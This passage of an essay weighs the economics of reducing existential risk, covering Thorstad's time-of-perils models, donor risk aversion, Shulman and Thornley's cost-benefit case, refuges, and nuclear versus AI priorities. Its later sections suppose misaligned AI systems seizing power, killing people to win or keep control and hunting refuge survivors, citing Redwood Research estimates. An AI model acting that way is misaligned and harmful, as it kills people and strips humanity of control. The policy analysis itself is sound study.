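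Health charities also have diminishing returns. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell (2021), the first $1 million of malaria nets goes to the places with the most malaria and saves lives for $5,000 each, and another $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves lives for $8,000 each. GiveWell expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time, and quickly if donations grow fast.

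The charities also couldn't absorb the largest sums. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and preventing all those deaths at $5,500 each would cost $3.3 billion a year if the price never rose. A foundation with $1 billion can choose between nets and AI safety at roughly the prices above, but a government with $300 billion would run out of people to protect from malaria and have to turn to costlier forms of health care. With that much money to spend, AI safety might still be among the best options even at $25,000 a life.

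Todd concluded that reducing existential risk is a contender for top priority even if only the interests of people alive today count, but that it is clearly the top priority only for people who give at least moderate weight to future generations. He suggested that they would have to value future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

### If the danger never passes

Longtermists usually put that multiple far higher than 100, because humanity could last for millions of years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high can't take such a future for granted. His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% a century, but nearly a thousand centuries'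 worth at 0.1%.

Suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all that may follow. The action is therefore worth *fv*, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future humanity would then have. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

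In this model, counting the whole future multiplies the value of the work by only about 12. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% removes a tenth of it, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century of human life, or 82 billion life-years at today's population. The same cut saves about 6.6 billion life-years for people alive today.

The multiple becomes enormous only if the danger soon passes. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the idea that it will the time of perils hypothesis. The table compares his results for the same two-point cut in risk with the cut's value to people alive today.

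| Risk in later centuries | Centuries of human life gained | Multiple of the value to living people |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% forever | 0.1 | 12 |
| Falls to 1% after 2 centuries | 1.6 | 200 |
| Falls to 0.1% after 2 centuries | 16 | 2,000 |
| Falls to 0.1% after 10 centuries | 2.8 | 350 |
| Falls to 0.1% after 50 centuries | 0.1 | 12 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop that far that soon. Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no account of how that would cut the risk by the huge factor required. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as some have on clean air, but he thinks new technology drives most of the danger and countries will leave the spending to one another. Settling other planets would help against asteroids but do little against a hostile AI. He leaves aside the argument that a well-controlled AI could manage all later risks. For people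 worried about AI, that is the most important reason to expect safer centuries, so his case against the hypothesis is incomplete.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to the study of biotechnology risk from which Lewis borrowed his assumption. In one of that study's models, saving a life-year costs $18 to $50, counting future generations. With a 20% risk of extinction from all causes every century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, it rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per life-year.

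Those increases are so large because the model makes biological catastrophe less than a thousandth of the total risk, so people saved from a pandemic would soon face all the other dangers. AI would be a large part of the total for anyone who accepts the high estimates. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk. The earlier $10 billion project, which removes 1% of the AI risk, then costs about $2 per life-year on Thorstad's assumptions, even if it protects only this century.

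The number of future people could also be much smaller than longtermists suppose. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, or up to about four times the number alive today. Birth rates might recover, and Thorstad urges caution about such distant forecasts. But if the projection is even roughly right, counting future lives equally would multiply the stakes by less than Todd's threshold of 10.

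Alexandrie and Eden add that preventing extinction needn't be the best goal even for people who value all generations equally. In most standard economic models, how many children people have depends on their incomes and wealth. A war that killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its factories and houses would leave each survivor about as rich as before, so survivors would have as many children as usual and the population would permanently be half as large as it would otherwise have been. Preventing such a war would protect the future in proportion to the lives it saved at the time, as preventing extinction does.

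These arguments barely weaken the present-generation case. A 20% risk of extinction each century reduces the remaining life expectancy of people alive today by only about 5%, and their loss from extinction is the same whether humanity would otherwise have lasted a thousand years or a billion. Thorstad accepts that some work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to the living, and says that his arguments do little to challenge it. If extinction risk stays high, the living also account for about a twelfth of everything at stake instead of a negligible share.

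Ranking AI risk first is harder to defend in such a world. Howie Lempel, then at 80,000 Hours, tweeted that he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years. He later asked people not to put much weight on the tweet. He was more comfortable saying the same about a future with only about ten times as many beings as are alive today. Twelve times as many is close to that figure.

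### Long odds

Some donors care how likely their money is to achieve anything, as well as how much good it does on average. A $5,000 donation to GiveWell's charities can be expected to save about one life. At the cheap end of Linch's range, $5,000 for AI safety buys a 1 in 200 million chance of saving everyone, which comes to 41 lives in expectation, but the donation will almost certainly have no effect.

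A single bednet also has long odds of saving a life, roughly 1 in 900 for a net that costs about $6. But nets protect different people, so enough of them will almost certainly save some lives. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 people. AI safety donors can't spread their risk this way, because their donations all aim to prevent the same catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't.

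Rethink Priorities modelled donors who dislike the thought that their money will turn out to have done nothing or caused harm. If a project's effect has a 45% chance of being harmful, even slight aversion of this kind makes the project worse than doing nothing. If that chance is 10%, the project still beats doing nothing under mild and sometimes moderate aversion, but it loses most of its lead over bednets. The organisation's own comparison tool assumes by default that any effect of a small AI safety project has a 30% chance of being harmful.

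The result changes if donors count lowering the probability of catastrophe as an achievement, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. Projects that are likely to have an effect, and likely to have a good one, then keep most of their value, and several remain more than ten times as good as bednets. This seems the better standard, because a smoke alarm makes a family safer even if their house never catches fire.

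Aversion to wasted effort also leads groups to make bad decisions. Suppose 500 donors could each fund a project that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Each might refuse because a 1 in 10,000 chance seems too small. If they all refused, they would together turn down a 5% chance of saving everyone alive. A person who cares more about avoiding terrible outcomes than about avoiding wasted donations has a reason to give extinction more weight than its expected deaths alone would justify.

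Governments already fund work that has only a small chance of preventing a disaster. By Chevalier's figures, ten years of NASA's asteroid work had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of saving the United States from an impact.

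## Where policy changes when future generations are left out

A government can decide which measures to fund without deciding whether AI risk is the best cause in the world. Shulman and Thornley claim in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025) that a government that counted only its living citizens might fund nearly the same measures as a longtermist government. They compare two policies. One funds every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The other, which they call a strong longtermist policy, starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They argue that the first policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the second.

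### Why the two policies overlap

Many of the measures that reduce existential risk most per dollar also save living people cheaply. Longtermists give high priority to AI safety research, early detection of new pathogens and safer laboratories, which are also in the $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley think Americans should buy for their own protection. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures that fail a cost-benefit test to be much less effective against existential risk. They illustrate this with a graph, but they placed the measures on it by judgement and call the positions provisional.

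Their other reason is that each measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Paying biomedical researchers to work more safely might halve the first probability, and a network that monitors waterways for pathogens might halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25, because it halves a risk that has already fallen to 0.5%. A longtermist government's extra measures would come on top of many others, so each would achieve less.

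This example works because both measures act on the same chain of events. A measure against pandemics hardly reduces the benefit of one against AI, and some measures strengthen each other. For example, a safety test does more good if a regulator can stop the release of a system that fails it.

The package would also leave most of the risk in place. On Ord's estimates, the risk of a global catastrophe this decade is about 1.85%, and Shulman and Thornley think the package would remove about 0.5 points. How much of the rest a longtermist government could remove depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. Under the earlier rule that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, a 1% AI risk would justify spending about $500 billion for Americans' sake. Starting from $1 billion, that would achieve about 73% of the risk reduction that $5 trillion would, for a tenth of the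 money. Returns would have to fall faster than this rule implies for the smaller sum to achieve "almost as much".

### Why a longtermist policy would overshoot

The longtermist premise can justify almost any expense. If 100 trillion future people are at stake, as in the earlier example, and each life is valued at $7 million, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $700 trillion, more than 20 years of American national income. If a government counts only living Americans, the same reduction is worth $2.3 billion.

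Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it took the larger number seriously. It could pay researchers high salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small risk. It could build colonies underground or in remote places, where residents would train to rebuild civilisation and never have contact with the outside world. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also keep living people from getting cures for diseases.

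They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it asks people to pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

A longtermist government might still look after living people. *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar* describes their argument that even an extremely longtermist society would spend heavily on living people's welfare, because people who are unhappy or lack basic necessities work less well. But that argument gives little reason to spend on people who have retired.

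### Ord's objections

Shulman and Thornley posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, and Ord disputed the overshoot argument in the comments. He wrote that many moral views treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and that these views need not demand extreme sacrifices. Someone might see humanity as a partnership stretching back 10,000 generations and not want to belong to the generation that breaks it. People can also count everyone equally, whenever they live, and still limit what a state may take from its citizens. Ord proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, until it exceeded spending on ice cream, with 1% of world income as a possible later target.

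Thornley replied that the paper was aimed at the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on the enormous number of possible future people. He agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said they don't tell a government how much risk $1 billion must remove to be worth spending. That is a real gap, because believing that extinction is especially bad doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it. But it doesn't follow that a government must stop exactly where cost-benefit analysis does, since governments often decide how much to spend without a formula.

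Ord also objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable", which he thought didn't clearly distinguish a policy that can't survive politically from one that is wrong. Voters elect leaders partly to act on ideals, and people admire leaders who moved ahead of public opinion, as some did over slavery. Thornley agreed that arguing for future generations is not undemocratic, but still thought it would be wrong for a government to go far beyond what its citizens are willing to pay.

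To test this, Ord imagined a policy that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life in expectation. At $100 million a life, it is very wasteful, but few people would call it undemocratic. Thornley accepted the example and said that a policy is democratically unacceptable only if its cost exceeds what people are willing to pay by a large total amount as well as by a large factor. On that reading, modest government spending on the distant future could be democratically acceptable even if it failed a cost-benefit test.

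Ord also doubted that cost-benefit arguments persuade many people. They can persuade civil servants who have to apply such tests, but he thought they bored or repelled many voters and politicians, who might respond better to an appeal to future generations. Thornley answered that he was proposing a criterion for choosing policies, and that campaigners could defend the policies that meet it with any argument that works, including longtermist ones. Ord said this showed that their views were close.

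Ord's doubts about the numbers are harder to answer. On the cautious inputs, the American package passes by a fairly small margin, so its least effective parts would probably fail if officials tested them separately. Ord estimated that Britain's benefits would be about 25 times smaller than America's. If governments outside the United States can justify only a little spending for their own citizens, concern for future generations would add much more to their budgets. Thornley replied that the inputs were deliberately cautious and that countries could share the costs. When Ord pointed out that international agreements are hard to reach, Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He drew on legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that the treaty succeeded because cutting these chemicals was in America's interest even if it acted alone.

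### A promise to go no further

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics, even in private conversations with officials and even after governments have funded everything that passes it. Under this advice, longtermists can still try to persuade the public to care more about the distant future, but they shouldn't urge governments to spend more than the public is willing to pay.

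One reason is respect for other citizens' preferences. Another is that people may refuse to work with longtermists if they fear that longtermists would sacrifice them once in power. Shulman and Thornley compare this to Derek Parfit's example of a man stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue him only if he convinces her that he will pay once he is home and no longer needs her help. A commitment would likewise let longtermists cooperate with people who don't share their views, and neither side would waste money lobbying against the other.

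The value of the commitment depends on the standard, which governments can change. Shulman and Thornley suggest writing it into executive orders and laws, but a new president can reverse an executive order, as Trump did in 2025 when he restored the older rules on discounting. If an agency assigns no dollar value to preventing deaths, as the EPA now does for some air pollution, it can reject measures that living citizens would gladly pay for. Longtermists would need to promise to follow sound cost-benefit analysis, not whatever method an agency uses.

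### Refuges and what people would pay for them

Shulman and Thornley identify three areas where policy changes when future generations are left out: refuges, spending on measures too expensive to pass a cost-benefit test, and the priority of nuclear war. With advanced AI, policy also changes on long delays and on futures in which people survive but are not in control.

A refuge is a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Suppose the United States spends $16.5 billion over ten years on refuges for 10,000 people, and there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside. The refuges would save 100 lives in expectation, at $165 million each, more than ten times the Department of Transportation's value of a life. But if the survivors have a 50% chance of rebuilding, the refuges cut the risk of existential catastrophe by half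 a percentage point. Refuges would probably help more after a pandemic or nuclear war than after an AI takeover, since a hostile AI could search for the survivors.

Ordinary citizens might still want to pay for refuges. Shulman and Thornley call the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments, such as protecting wilderness or future generations, their "altruistic willingness to pay." They agree with Sunstein and the legal scholar Eric Posner that cost-benefit analysis should include it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for humanity's long-term survival, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

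American agencies have already counted this kind of benefit. When the Department of Justice set rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. When it wrote rules for prisons, it also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. A federal court struck down an Interior Department rule on environmental damages partly because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

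A common objection is that people who care about others also care about what those others pay, so counting only the benefits would exaggerate how much they want the government to spend. This doesn't apply to refuges, because future generations won't pay for the ones built now. Another objection is that charities should pay for moral causes. But some people will contribute only if they know others will too, and a government can guarantee that.

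It is uncertain whether people would pay $5. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, which Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were told to assume that future life would be much better. These results suggest that longtermists could change people's minds. However, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports that arguments do little to change how highly people rank preventing extinction among other goals. In the five studies in its later version, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the 2,147 participants from the United States and China already considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved more resources. Support may therefore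 exist without persuasion, although telling a researcher that a cause deserves more money is easier than paying for it.

### Nuclear war or AI

Even within the same budget, a longtermist would move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing AI risk. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* treats AI and engineered pathogens as urgent extinction threats, and nuclear war and climate change as serious setbacks that humanity would probably survive.

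The table uses Ord's estimates for the next century and assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive.

| What counts | Nuclear war | AI | AI risk as a multiple of nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Average chance of being killed, if AI kills everyone | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Average chance of being killed, if AI kills half of humanity | 3% | 5% | 1.6 |

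If nuclear risk is somewhat cheaper to reduce than AI risk, a government that counts only deaths among people alive today should spend its next dollar on reducing nuclear risk. A longtermist would do so only if nuclear risk were about 100 times cheaper to reduce. Shulman and Thornley add that a nuclear war would leave humanity more vulnerable to other disasters, which narrows the difference between the two positions.

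The factor of 100 also assumes that the population would recover after a nuclear war, which Alexandrie and Eden don't take for granted. If a war kills 61% of people and the population never recovers, it also prevents 61% of future lives. The longtermist's multiple then falls from 100 to 3.3, which is also the multiple for living people if AI kills everyone. Recovery is more plausible after a pandemic, which leaves factories standing. But Alexandrie and Eden report, in a chapter summary collected in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), that only one of the three population models they examine clearly predicts recovery.

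### Expensive measures and long delays

Some measures are too expensive for a government that counts only living citizens. Suppose restrictions on AI cost $1 trillion in lost output and cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. On the cautious American inputs, that reduction is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so the restrictions cost about 15 times as much as they are worth. A longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people would count the same reduction as 10 billion expected lives saved, at $100 each.

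Delay widens the difference further, because people alive today may miss a cure for ageing. In a summary that Tremlett collected, Ord says that bringing progress forward can rarely compete with reducing existential risk, because the value of earlier progress doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future. By the same reasoning, delay matters little to a longtermist. If humanity would otherwise last a million equally good years, a one-year delay loses about a millionth of the total value, so it is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by more than 0.0001 percentage points.

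If only people alive today count, the earlier threshold requires each year of delay to cut the risk by about 0.76 percentage points. A 20-year ban would therefore have to cut it by about 15 points, compared with only 0.002 points for a longtermist. The difference shrinks if the future is short. If humanity could expect only another 500 years, a longtermist would need a one-year delay to cut the risk by 0.2 points.

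### Futures in which people survive without control

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of living people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually control, so even a slight wish to keep people alive might be enough. The systems might still kill many people to win or keep power. One reader thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that they would care even slightly about keeping people alive, which implies far more deaths.

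Leaving out future generations affects which safeguards a government would choose. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and a takeover would kill half of humanity. A measure that lowers the chance to 9% would save 41 million lives in expectation. A measure that instead reduces the share killed to 40% would save 82 million. A government that counts only deaths should prefer the second measure, but a strong longtermist would see little value in it because humanity would be just as likely to lose control of its future.

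The government's choice changes if it also counts the survivors' loss of control. If living under AI control is more than a third as bad as dying, preventing the takeover is the better choice for living people too.

Longtermists may also want to improve futures in which no catastrophe happens. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future would then be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the value of the best achievable future, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%. He isn't sure the second goal deserves priority, because progress on it may be much harder. If he is right about its importance, however, comparing policies only by how much existential risk they remove misses differences in how good they would make the surviving futures.

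MacAskill's suggestions include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, deciding who may use the resources of space, and working out what rights digital minds should have. He accepts that special duties to people alive today generally favour work on survival. But living people have a direct interest in preventing a dictatorship they would live under. They have much less to gain from rules about distant star systems, unless they expect to live long enough to go there.
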